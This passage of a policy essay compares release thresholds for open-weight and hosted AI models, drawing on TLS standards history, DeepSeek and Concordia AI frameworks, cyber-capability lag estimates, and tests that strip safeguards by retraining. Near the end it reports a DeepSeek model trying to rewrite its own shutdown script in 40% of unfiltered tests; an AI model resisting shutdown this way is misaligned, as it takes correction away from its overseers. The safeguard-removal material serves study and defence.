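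The banks eventually found a way to stay with the IETF's standard. The American standards agency NIST ran a project on the problem with JPMorgan Chase, U.S. Bank and several suppliers. Its draft guide, Souppaya, Barker and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, accepted only methods that left TLS 1.3 unchanged and required no alternative standard, which excluded ETS as a standard. It demonstrated three:

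| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Reused Diffie–Hellman keys | The company supplies each server with a *b* that lasts for a limited period, and keeps a copy until it no longer needs the recorded traffic. |
| Stored session keys | The server picks a fresh *b* as usual, and the company collects the key that encrypts each connection. |
| Break and inspect | A device between the two machines decrypts the traffic, examines it and encrypts it again. |

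Reusing *b* is the technique that the IETF had declined to standardise and ETSI had adopted. A company can do it on its own servers without permission from a standards body, because nothing in the connection reveals it. The final guide, by Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025), came out in September 2025, and Housley and staff of both banks were among its co-authors.

The banks therefore got much of what they had asked for, nine years after Kennedy's email and without a change to the standard. Because the IETF refused, companies have to set up inspection deliberately on their own machines, and ordinary TLS software does not offer it as an option to public websites. The direct harm to the IETF was a quarrel over a name. There may also be hidden harm, since some servers may appear to provide forward secrecy when they do not, and outsiders can hardly count servers in private data centres.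 ETS did not noticeably slow adoption of the main standard. In January 2026, *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026) described TLS 1.3 as widely used and required it for new protocols.

### When the losing side can publish a model

The banks' departure did little harm because they still needed to connect to their customers. A bank that switched to a protocol browsers didn't support could not have offered online banking, so even ETSI's variant had to work with ordinary TLS software. And a bank that weakens its encryption mainly exposes its own customers and staff.

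A developer that wants to publish an AI model does not need other people's cooperation in the same way. Suppose a standards group decides that nobody should publish the weights of a model above a certain level of skill in biology until better safeguards exist. A developer that argued against the rule and lost can still publish from a country that has not adopted it, and may already be based in one. People everywhere can then download the model, including in countries that enforce the rule, and persuading the developer to return would not undo the release.

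A closed developer that walks out does less lasting damage than an open-weight developer, because a government can order it to stop serving customers in that country, and the developer can add the missing safeguards if it later accepts the rule. Open-weight developers can therefore make a stronger threat in negotiations, whether or not their argument is better.

The number of developers also matters in a way it did not for TLS. If 95% of servers follow an encryption standard, roughly 95% of servers are safer, but a single developer that breaks a rule against publishing a dangerous model can put it in everybody's hands. Suppose ten developers can train such a model and each independently has a 5% chance of publishing it despite the rule. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty developers it is about 64%, and with four it is 19%. Real decisions are not independent,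 because once one developer has published, the others can say that their own releases add little risk, so the rule may collapse quickly after the first defection.

Few developers are likely to want to leave. Companies that publish weights usually hope to profit from them indirectly, for example by selling a hosted version, attracting engineers or getting businesses to build on their models. They need customers in large markets, and they rely on sites such as Hugging Face and on cloud providers to reach them. A developer who broke a rule adopted by both the United States and the European Union could lose much of its access to these customers and platforms if governments and platforms enforced the rule.

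Both Internet disputes support this argument to some extent. Organisations with many customers put up with a great deal to stay in the common system. Mozilla accepted a closed module it disliked and kept its audience. The largest banks adapted to the IETF's protocol even though a recognised standards body backed the banks' own.

But the argument is about typical developers, and one unusual developer can defeat a rule against publication. A team that has government funding, or that believes all models should be public, may not care about customers in Europe. A criminal group also needs only one copy of a dangerous model, which it can get from anywhere.

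The desire for markets is therefore a better protection when few developers can build the model. This is usually true when a capability first appears, but less so as training gets cheaper. A rule that eventually fails can still be useful if the developers most likely to defect are some way behind the leaders, because the delay gives governments and companies time to prepare, for instance by fixing software flaws that the new models can find.

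A group that expects someone to leave should compare the strict rule with a milder one that everyone would follow. The milder rule might allow publication once the developer has filtered the training data and passed an agreed set of tests. Let *q* be the chance that somebody publishes despite the strict rule, and let *r* be the share of the harm that the milder rule would prevent. If an unprotected release would cause harm *H*, the expected harm is *qH* under the strict rule and (1 − *r*)*H* under the milder one. The milder rule is therefore better when *r* is greater than 1 − *q*. For example, it has to prevent more than 60% of the harm if *q* is 40%, but only more than 10% if *q* is 90%.

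This calculation leaves out the value of delay, which favours the strict rule, and the benefits of open models, which favour the milder one. Both *r* and *q* are hard to estimate. People can remove many safeguards from a published model, so *r* may be much lower than laboratory results suggest. Developers who oppose the strict rule have a reason to exaggerate *q* by threatening to leave. The group should check where a developer's customers and hosting are before believing the threat.

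It is worth trying concessions that leave the safeguard intact before adopting a milder rule. EFF was willing to withdraw its objection to EME in return for a promise that took away none of the studios' rights under copyright law. An AI group might offer a similar promise to open-weight developers, who often argue that published models are safer because outsiders can examine them. Closed developers could agree not to sue or ban researchers who test their safeguards in good faith and report what they find. This would not make up for a ban on publishing, but closed developers would have to give up something too.

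The group should also avoid creating a dependence like the one on Widevine. If a rule required every model host to run one company's closed filter, that company could decide which small hosts stayed in business, and developers who would otherwise have complied would have a reason to leave. An open specification that several filters could meet would avoid this, provided at least one adequate filter was free to use and redistribute.

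Finally, a developer that leaves may look for a friendlier body to approve its model, as the banks' side went to ETSI. The IETF could not stop ETSI from writing a weaker protocol, but it could insist on a different name because it owned the original. An AI group should also own the name of its standard and state who may claim to comply. Otherwise a developer could pass an easier test elsewhere and advertise the result under the same name, and customers who would have avoided the model might not notice the difference.

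## Writing a threshold that covers both kinds of release

A group that owns the name of its standard still has to decide which models may carry it, and that depends mostly on the safety threshold. To set one, rule-writers mainly measure the computing used in training, score what the model can do, compare the model with what people can already get, or estimate the worst anyone could do with it and leave room for error. All four methods can apply to open-weight and closed models, but they often give different results for the same model.

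### Four forms of threshold

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeded 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. An open-source developer also loses its exemption from some documentation duties. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models that fall below the threshold.

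A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. For a standard language model it is roughly

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens,

where a token is a fragment of text, often part of a word. The computer needs about two operations per weight to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 200 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the European line.

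Nobody can lower this count of training compute by making a model do badly in a test. The main objection is that computing is a poor guide to danger. Özcan and colleagues treat a model's size as a rough proxy for its ability, and think it is no longer a very good one. Through distillation, a developer can train a small model on the answers of a much larger one and pass on much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computing. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants leading closed developers to consider selling American open-weight developers the right to distill their models.

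The count can also mislead in the other direction. The Chinese developer Moonshot cut hacking data before it published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). If that makes a model safer, the number of operations will barely change. The count also stays the same whether the developer publishes the weights or not. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) finds significant gaps in how European rules address the cyber risks of open-weight models.

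A threshold can instead use absolute capability. The developer must act if S ≥ T, where S is the model's score on a test of some dangerous skill and T is a fixed number. Many companies' if-then commitments work this way, although they usually describe the level in words. This kind of threshold addresses the danger directly, but S depends heavily on how testers run the model. A model that refuses to answer will score badly even if its weights contain the skill. T also goes out of date as defences improve or attacks get cheaper.

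Under a marginal-risk threshold, the developer must act if S − B ≥ d, where B is the score of the best alternative that people already have and d is the limit on the increase. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning when it published gpt-oss. Open-weight developers have good reason to like it, since withholding a model that adds no risk deprives people of its benefits without protecting anyone. The main objection is that B rises whenever somebody publishes a stronger model, which raises the score that later models may reach.

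The last form combines a worst-case test with a safety margin, and requires the developer to act if W + M ≥ U. W is the model's score after testers remove its safeguards or retrain it for harm, U is the level judged unacceptable, and M is the required margin between them. The main objection is that M involves guesswork. If it is too small, a dangerous model passes, and if it is too large, developers have to hold back harmless ones. Someone with authority also has to choose U.

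### Four thresholds applied to the same models

Suppose a benchmark scores models from 0 to 100 on breaking into simulated company networks. The scores here are invented. The best model that anyone can download scores 52 in a worst-case test, and a government has judged a score of 70 unacceptable for a publicly available tool. Model D is closed, so it appears once as a hosted service and once as if its developer had published the weights.

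| Model | Compute: over 10²⁵ operations? | Absolute capability: 50 or more as released? | Marginal risk: worst case at least 10 above 52? | Worst case plus a margin of 15: 70 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: large, trained on filtered data | 3 × 10²⁵: yes | 35: no | 41: no | 56: no |
| B: small, distilled from a stronger model | 4 × 10²⁴: no | 42: no | 66: yes | 81: yes |
| C: slightly better than the best downloadable model | 8 × 10²⁴: no | 54: yes | 58: no | 73: yes |
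| D: closed, hosted | 9 × 10²⁵: yes | 30: no | 50: no | 65: no |
| D: with its weights published | 9 × 10²⁵: yes | 61: yes | 70: yes | 85: yes |

Each form of the threshold flags a different set of models. Model A triggers only the compute threshold, so its developer would bear the modest cost of an evaluation that finds little. Model B is a more serious problem. It triggers neither simple threshold, because it took little computing to train and refuses most hacking requests as released, but an attacker who retrains it gets a tool only four points below the unacceptable level.

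People who accept every score in the table can still disagree about Model C. Someone who favours marginal risk could argue that attackers gain only six points. Someone who favours a safety margin could respond that C is only 12 points below the limit, that attackers may learn to get more out of it, and that its release cannot be reversed. For Model D, the score depends on whether the model is hosted or its weights are published. Attackers who try to get past its filters reach 50, but they would reach 70 with the weights. Compute is the only measure that gives the same result for both kinds of release.

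A published model needs a margin even when it is tested with its safeguards stripped, because the worst-case test measures only what testers can achieve on the day with the methods they know. The margin allows for what they missed and for methods that people discover later. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says its tests probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because the testers made no special effort to bring out their best performance. Testers can also underestimate a closed model, but its developer can tighten the filters when it learns of the mistake, so a smaller margin is reasonable.

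### How a marginal-risk rule lets the baseline climb

Suppose only the marginal-risk rule applies, and four models come out one after another. Each scores nine points more than the last, just under the ten that would trigger the rule.

| Release | Best downloadable model beforehand | New model | Increase | Total increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 52 | 61 | 9 | 9 |
| Second | 61 | 70 | 9 | 18 |
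| Third | 70 | 79 | 9 | 27 |
| Fourth | 79 | 88 | 9 | 36 |

No release triggers the rule, yet the second reaches the level the government judged unacceptable. In general, *n* releases that each stay just under the allowed increase *d* can raise the baseline by almost *n* × *d*. The four models may come from four developers, and each developer can truthfully say that its model added little. With the 15-point margin, the first of these models would have triggered the rule, since 61 + 15 is 76.

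The group could fix the baseline at a certain date and limit the total increase since then. With a limit of ten points, the second release would trigger the rule. But suppose a developer outside the agreement publishes a model that scores 79. The fixed baseline would then hold back a compliant developer's model that scores 65, which would annoy that developer and do little for safety, because attackers could already download the higher-scoring model.

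A better fix is to set the allowed increase to zero. A model above the limit would be excused only if it were no stronger than one that people can already download. Such a release could not raise the baseline, except by small amounts missed because of test error. The rule would still need to consider price, because two models with the same score may cost very different amounts to run. For tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost at $12.50 a task for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. It used the developers' advertised prices, so what people actually pay may differ. A criminal with a small budget gains a lot from that price difference, even if the models' benchmark scores are the same.

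### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Two recent Chinese documents try to deal with these problems. In November 2026, Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, which publishes the open-weight GLM models, proposed the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) for open-weight models close to the frontier. It borrows its "red lines" (outcomes judged unacceptable) and "yellow lines" (early warnings) from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, then discusses how far from those lines an open-weight model should stay.

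Their answer has four dimensions:

- Deployment environment (E) covers where and how people run the model, including any oversight.
- Threat source (T) covers who or what could cause the harm, from criminals to faults in the model.
- Enabling capability (C) is what the model can do without additional safeguards.
- Societal resilience (R) is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example by fixing software quickly or checking orders for synthetic DNA.

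A model crosses the threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. Tse and colleagues assign no numbers to the dimensions and want one overall judgement instead of a separate test for each.

The first three dimensions explain why the same capability should trigger the rule earlier for an open-weight model. Publication makes the deployment environment harder to control and gives every kind of threat source access at once. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and organisations with resources comparable to the original developer's. The interaction between these groups matters most, because a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and republish it, allowing ordinary users to run the dangerous version without any special skill.

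Testers should also measure a different capability in each case. For a closed model, they can test the system that customers will use, with its filters and monitoring. For an open-weight model, they have to measure the most capability a well-resourced attacker could get from it by retraining, which is why B and the published version of D do so much worse in the worst-case columns above.

Reviewers then put the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for versions that other people have modified, and the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer has to restrict or stage the release, for instance by giving approved researchers access or running a hosted service while reviewers consider whether the weights can be published. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

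The yellow zone affects the two kinds of developer most differently, because a closed developer can add safeguards and keep selling its model, while an open-weight developer has to delay or limit publication. Tse and colleagues offer Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of how to do this. Approved security partners tested the model first, Z.ai then released a hosted version, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

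The framework makes a good case for a lower threshold, but it isn't enough to write a rule from. Two careful reviewers could put the same model in different zones, and a developer that wants to publish will prefer the reviewer who chooses green. Another difficulty is that, according to Tse and colleagues, a model can be acceptable in one society and too dangerous in another, depending on how resilient each is. A company can account for this with a hosted service by offering it in one country and withholding it in another. Published weights reach every country, so it would make sense to use the resilience of the most vulnerable places, or at least of those where an attack would do the most harm.

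Tse and colleagues also scale the amount of testing by comparing a model with the best closed models, so one that is far less capable needs only light checks. They recognise that small increases can add up over many releases, and ask developers to review the threshold periodically. But the comparison still has the weakness of a marginal-risk rule. As closed models improve, a model of the same ability qualifies for lighter checks, even if society has become no better at coping with it.

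### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for deciding which models to release. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest one anyone can download and with the leading closed models. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company makes these comparisons separately for each kind of risk, so a model that is mediocre overall can still be in the top tier for hacking.

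| Tier | Position in one area of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest downloadable model, but below the closed frontier | An analysis against red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Committee approval, and an analysis showing a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, which DeepSeek records internally |

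DeepSeek tests every model without its server-side filters before publishing the weights. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) adds that for L2 models, DeepSeek prioritizes measures that keep working after publication and considers releasing in stages. DeepSeek also records both the marginal contribution of a release and its cumulative contribution, which a simple marginal-risk rule leaves out. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

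ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that hosting a model online and publishing its weights need separate approvals. This is the most useful part of the policy for anyone writing a common rule, because each decision is about one model and one way of releasing it, rather than whether the developer is "open" or "closed". Model D, for example, could be approved as a hosted service but not for download.

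The L1 tier also keeps the baseline from climbing, because a model weaker than the best downloadable one cannot raise it. The baseline can still climb in L2, where the protection comes from the red lines and from the people who judge how close a model is to them.

However, the tiers move as models improve. In the invented example, the best downloadable model scores 52 and the best closed one 70. Suppose both improve by three points a month. A model that scores 70 is in L3 today. Next month the closed frontier is at 73, so the same model is in L2. In seven months the best downloadable model is at 73, and the model is in L1, although its weights haven't changed. A developer can therefore avoid the conditions for L3 by waiting. Waiting would lose it some commercial advantage and give defenders time to prepare, but the policy's strictest tier never applies to any level of capability for long.

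L3 may seldom apply. If open-weight models are some months behind the closed frontier, few will match it in any area, and most will be in L1 or L2. A fair comparison is also difficult. DeepSeek can normally test a rival's closed model only through its service, where filters may lower the score. It would then be comparing its own model without safeguards to a rival's model that still has them. This would err on the side of caution by placing some models in L3 that do not belong there.

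The larger weakness is that DeepSeek judges itself. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers, and that DeepSeek does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the margin for top-tier models. The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as security, legal and product, and it may invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. DeepSeek keeps the teams that evaluate models apart from those that release them, which helps. The policy is too new for anyone to know how strictly the company will apply it, and 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with business.

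Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the risks that publishing makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing increases it. DeepSeek includes it and tests for it without the server's filters. About a week before DeepSeek published its policy, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. This is some evidence for DeepSeek's choice, because people who download weights run them without those filters, but one result for one model does not settle the question.

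### How far open weights trail in hacking

The practical effect of any of these thresholds depends on how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones. AISI measured this delay for hacking by matching each open-weight model to a closed model of similar ability and comparing their release dates. In July 2026 the strongest open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, it did about as well as a closed model from February. On longer simulated attacks it did about as well as one from the previous November. AISI therefore put the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

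The longer tests are probably closer to a real attack. One simulates a company network of about 20 machines, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps. AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. But AISI has fewer of these networks than short tasks and treats the results as weaker evidence. The simulated networks also lack the defenders who sometimes notice an intruder at a real company.

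Other estimates are similar. In October 2026 Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026, reports that Moonshot's model matched one that Anthropic had released in June. Moonshot published the weights in November, a delay of about five months. The model reached this level even though Moonshot had cut hacking data, and it might have done better without the cut.

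The delay is somewhat shorter for general ability. Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged four months since January 2026, slightly more than Raschka's estimate of three months. A threshold for hacking should therefore use the cyber estimates, and a threshold for biology needs its own estimate, which AISI's tests cannot provide.

A delay in months can also look very different from a gap in scores. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability* that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2% for hacking in a British and American study in July, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. If the best models are improving quickly, even a gap this large may close in a few months.

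A model that trails the best closed ones can still be harmful. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in Firefox, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to find the flaw. Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Tse and colleagues hold up the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example, and Epoch AI estimates that the model was at least six months behind the best closed ones.

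### What the delay does to a threshold set for closed models

Companies mostly wrote their first thresholds for models they hosted themselves. Suppose such a threshold requires filters and identity checks at a score of 70. If open-weight models trail closed ones by six months, a model with the same ability and none of those protections will be available for download about six months after the first closed model reaches 70. AISI calls this interval "preparation time" because defenders can use it to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models.

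A lower threshold for open weights shortens the time before the rule affects open-weight developers. If the closed frontier improves by *g* points a month, open weights trail by *k* months, and the open-weight threshold is *m* points lower, the first open-weight model will reach its threshold *k* − *m*/*g* months after the first closed model reaches the higher one. With invented figures of three points a month, a six-month delay and a 15-point difference, the gap is 6 − 15/3, or one month.

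This is much less time than standards bodies usually need, as the delays in the IETF's AI Preferences and TLS groups suggest. If a group waits for a closed model to cross its threshold before discussing open weights, it will probably still be arguing when the first comparable weights appear. Groups therefore need to agree in advance on both thresholds and what each will require.

The group could also use the closed threshold as an early warning. When a closed developer reports that its model has crossed the threshold, software makers, hospitals and government agencies would learn that open-weight models with similar capabilities may be available in four to seven months. The estimate would be rough. AISI warns that two closed models made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and its July figures could not show whether open-weight models would match them. The December result for Kimi K3.1 Pro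 suggests that the delay has broadly held since then.

### A draft rule

A single rule can cover both hosted and open-weight models if it applies separately to each way of releasing a model, although Hedlin expects open-weight models to need a different regulatory regime. The rule might read: "A developer may offer a model to the public by a given route only if the worst-case score for that route, plus the margin for that route, is below the limit." For a hosted service, the testers would try to get past the filters. For published weights, they would remove the safeguards and retrain the model for harm. In the invented example, the margin might be 5 points for hosting and 15 for publishing. Developers could then host models A and D and publish the weights of A, but could not release B or C by either route.

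C's developer could reasonably complain, because C is only six points better than a model that people already have. The zero-increase exception would not cover C, because it is for models that are no stronger, and no cheaper to misuse, than one attackers can already download. But the developer could filter the training data further and try again, or publish a version that scores below 55.

Worst-case tests are expensive, so the group also needs a cheap way to decide who must run them. Compute suits this because a wrong answer only leads to an unnecessary test. But a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would not include B. The group could lower the threshold to 10²⁴, or also include any model trained mainly on the answers of a model that itself needed testing.

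The margin should be based on evidence as far as possible. Testers could take models that developers published a year ago and measure how much better outsiders have made them at the dangerous task since then. If the gains ranged from 4 to 12 points, a margin of 15 would have covered all of them. The group should repeat the measurement regularly, because better tools might make the next year's gains larger.

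A standards body should leave the choice of limit to governments. For hosted services, each government can set its own limit and require companies to follow it within its borders. This does not work for published weights. If one country sets the limit at 70 and another at 85, a developer in the second country can publish a model that scores 75 in a worst-case test, and people in the first can download it. The most permissive government with a capable developer would in effect choose the limit for everyone. Governments would therefore have to agree on one limit for published weights, though they could keep their own for hosted models.

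## Testing a model before its weights are published

A common limit for published weights is useful only if two laboratories testing the same model would get roughly the same score. At the moment they might not, because developers and outside testers have never agreed on how hard to try to make a model dangerous.

### What a test of the released model misses

Most public safety tests measure whether a model refuses. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests, including when users try common tricks to get around a refusal, while still answering harmless ones. The index should help a company choose a model for its customers, and it is informative about closed models, whose users cannot change the weights. But a serious attacker would change an open-weight model's weights to stop it refusing, so the refusal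 score does not apply to the version they would use.

Testing only the version of a model meant for publication can greatly underestimate what the model can do after retraining. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's account of its gpt-oss test, gives results for several biology tests, one of which asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts scored about 20%. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI meant to publish scored zero because it refused to answer, but it beat the experts after OpenAI's staff retrained it.

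In hacking, the released and retrained versions did about equally well, because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking exercises. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measured the gap between models with their safeguards intact and the same models with safeguards removed, in two families, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. The gap widened as the models grew, so a test of the released version is probably most misleading for the largest models, which matter most.

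Few developers have tried to make their safeguards hard to remove. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) listed no tamper-resistant safeguards for Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick or xAI's Grok 1. DeepSeek now tests its models without the filters that run on its server, but refusals trained into the weights could still lower their scores on these tests.

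### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues imitated an attacker with skilled engineers, the ability to collect dangerous training data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's internal training methods, which few real attackers could match, to train one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and others to get better at biology or hacking.

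OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company wanted to know two things. It asked whether an attacker could bring the model up to its "High" level, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help with making a known biological threat. It also asked whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. The results for the retrained versions were:

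| Compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Better on long written answers, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | OpenAI had no human scores, but expected a professional to solve most of the exercises |
| o3, OpenAI's closed model | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the others | Worse on every test |
| Other open-weight models | Level or slightly ahead on most tests, clearly ahead on one | Not compared |

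OpenAI also asked SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, to help run four further tests. On those, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. On OpenAI's own tests, the retrained model had mostly scored below o3. This disagreement is small, since some of the scores have error ranges several points wide, but under a rule with a sharp cut-off, the verdict could depend on which tests were used.

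Even on the same test, reported scores can seem to conflict. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an OpenAI finding that gpt-oss scored 1.2 points below o3 on the one test where Wallace and colleagues reported the retrained version a point ahead of o3. The two figures presumably come from different versions of the model, or from the same version with different tools.

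In the hacking tests, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute this more to general failings, such as wasting time and giving up too soon, than to a lack of hacking knowledge. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve three-quarters of them. Someone privately searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live system the defenders would probably notice. The finding is about one model in 2025, and GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, which Epoch AI reported in October 2026, show how much open-weight models have improved since.

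Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not the open-weight models they compared it with, so they probably underestimated the competitors and overstated how much gpt-oss added to the existing risk. But they may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss fell short of the High level.

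### Taking knowledge out of the training data

A developer can avoid relying on refusals by making sure the model never learns the dangerous material. OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous biology text and roughly halving several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without halving those datasets. The two did about equally well in biology, so the halving had made little difference.

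In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) went much further, training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on the same amount of text. Before training some of them, they searched every document for terms found in papers on dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed any document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main training data. A less strict filter passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

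O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Models could score well on the original question set without knowing the biology, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format that hid the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that format, but did as well as the unfiltered model on general tests.

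The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, through as many as 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner. However, the whole attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $100 at three dollars an hour for each chip. Wallace and colleagues assumed a budget around ten thousand times larger. O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtering resists a low-budget attacker for longer than the alternatives do, but they did not test it against the well-funded attacker OpenAI had in mind.

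The models were also small. By the formula for training compute, training 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations, less than 1/400 of the European threshold. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), who list 16 unsolved problems in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, say it is unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. They add that filtering a whole field of science seems to work better than filtering a narrow topic or a habit such as toxic language.

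A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a passage containing the answer to each, as a search tool might, and the filtered models did well. A further safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous topics, made them much worse at using the passages. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents.

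A model trained without dangerous material can still use that material if someone supplies it, which can be an advantage for a closed developer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a host could connect such a model to a restricted library when a vetted scientist logs in. Virologists would keep the help they need. A developer that publishes its weights can't control what others connect to the model, so the same filtering protects less.

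### Safeguards that fail when somebody else tests them

Developers of safeguards have tended to overestimate how long they last. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a training method that its inventors called the first to withstand their own rigorous attacks. Other researchers then tried different attacks, and some worked. O'Brien and colleagues left the method out of their comparison, citing two later studies in which it struggled to resist retraining and made the model worse at ordinary writing. The inventors had thanked Xiangyu Qi, a co-author of one of those studies, for useful discussions of their work, which suggests the criticism was not hostile.

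According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that a safeguard withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of retraining, but outside testers have found that the best last only several hundred. The 10,000 steps reported in *Deep Ignorance* therefore need outside confirmation too. O'Brien and Casper are lead authors of both papers, so the 2026 paper's favourable account of filtering is not independent support. However, they attacked their own models for longer than any earlier study they found, and published the models so that others can attack them too.

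The number of training steps is also a poor measure of an attack, because one step can process a little text or a lot, and the choice of text can matter more than the number of steps. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis in evaluating these safeguards because studies use different attacks, assume different attackers and report different measures. It proposes a common set of attacks to run against every model. Casper and colleagues think no existing toolkit covers the full range of ways to modify a model. Testing all of them would take too many resources, and nobody yet knows which ones a tester could safely skip.

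### Two verdicts on one model

Suppose a developer filters dangerous biology out of a model's training data and sends the model to a university laboratory and a security company. As in the earlier example, the limit is 70 and the required margin for published weights is 15. Both testers remove the refusals. The university spends $100 on retraining and asks its questions without supplying any documents. The company spends $500,000 and lets the model search scientific papers. These scores are invented:

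| Money spent on retraining | Documents available? | Score | Score plus margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (the university's test) | No | 38 | 53 | Publish |
| $500,000 | No | 44 | 59 | Publish |
| $100 | Yes | 54 | 69 | Publish |
| $500,000 (the company's test) | Yes | 61 | 76 | Do not publish |

The two testers disagree partly about which attackers the rule should stop, and neither made a mistake. Someone worried about lone amateurs might accept the university's budget, but someone worried about hostile governments would not.

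They also disagree about search, and this disagreement is easier to test. The university could argue, as O'Brien and colleagues do, that the model adds little when an attacker could easily find the same dangerous information by searching. The company could reply that an amateur may not know what to search for or how to use the results, while a capable model might. A trial with novices could test this if the comparison group had a search engine. Casper and colleagues raise the related question of whether a model ignorant of a field uses search as well as one that knows the field, and they know of no direct test in large models.

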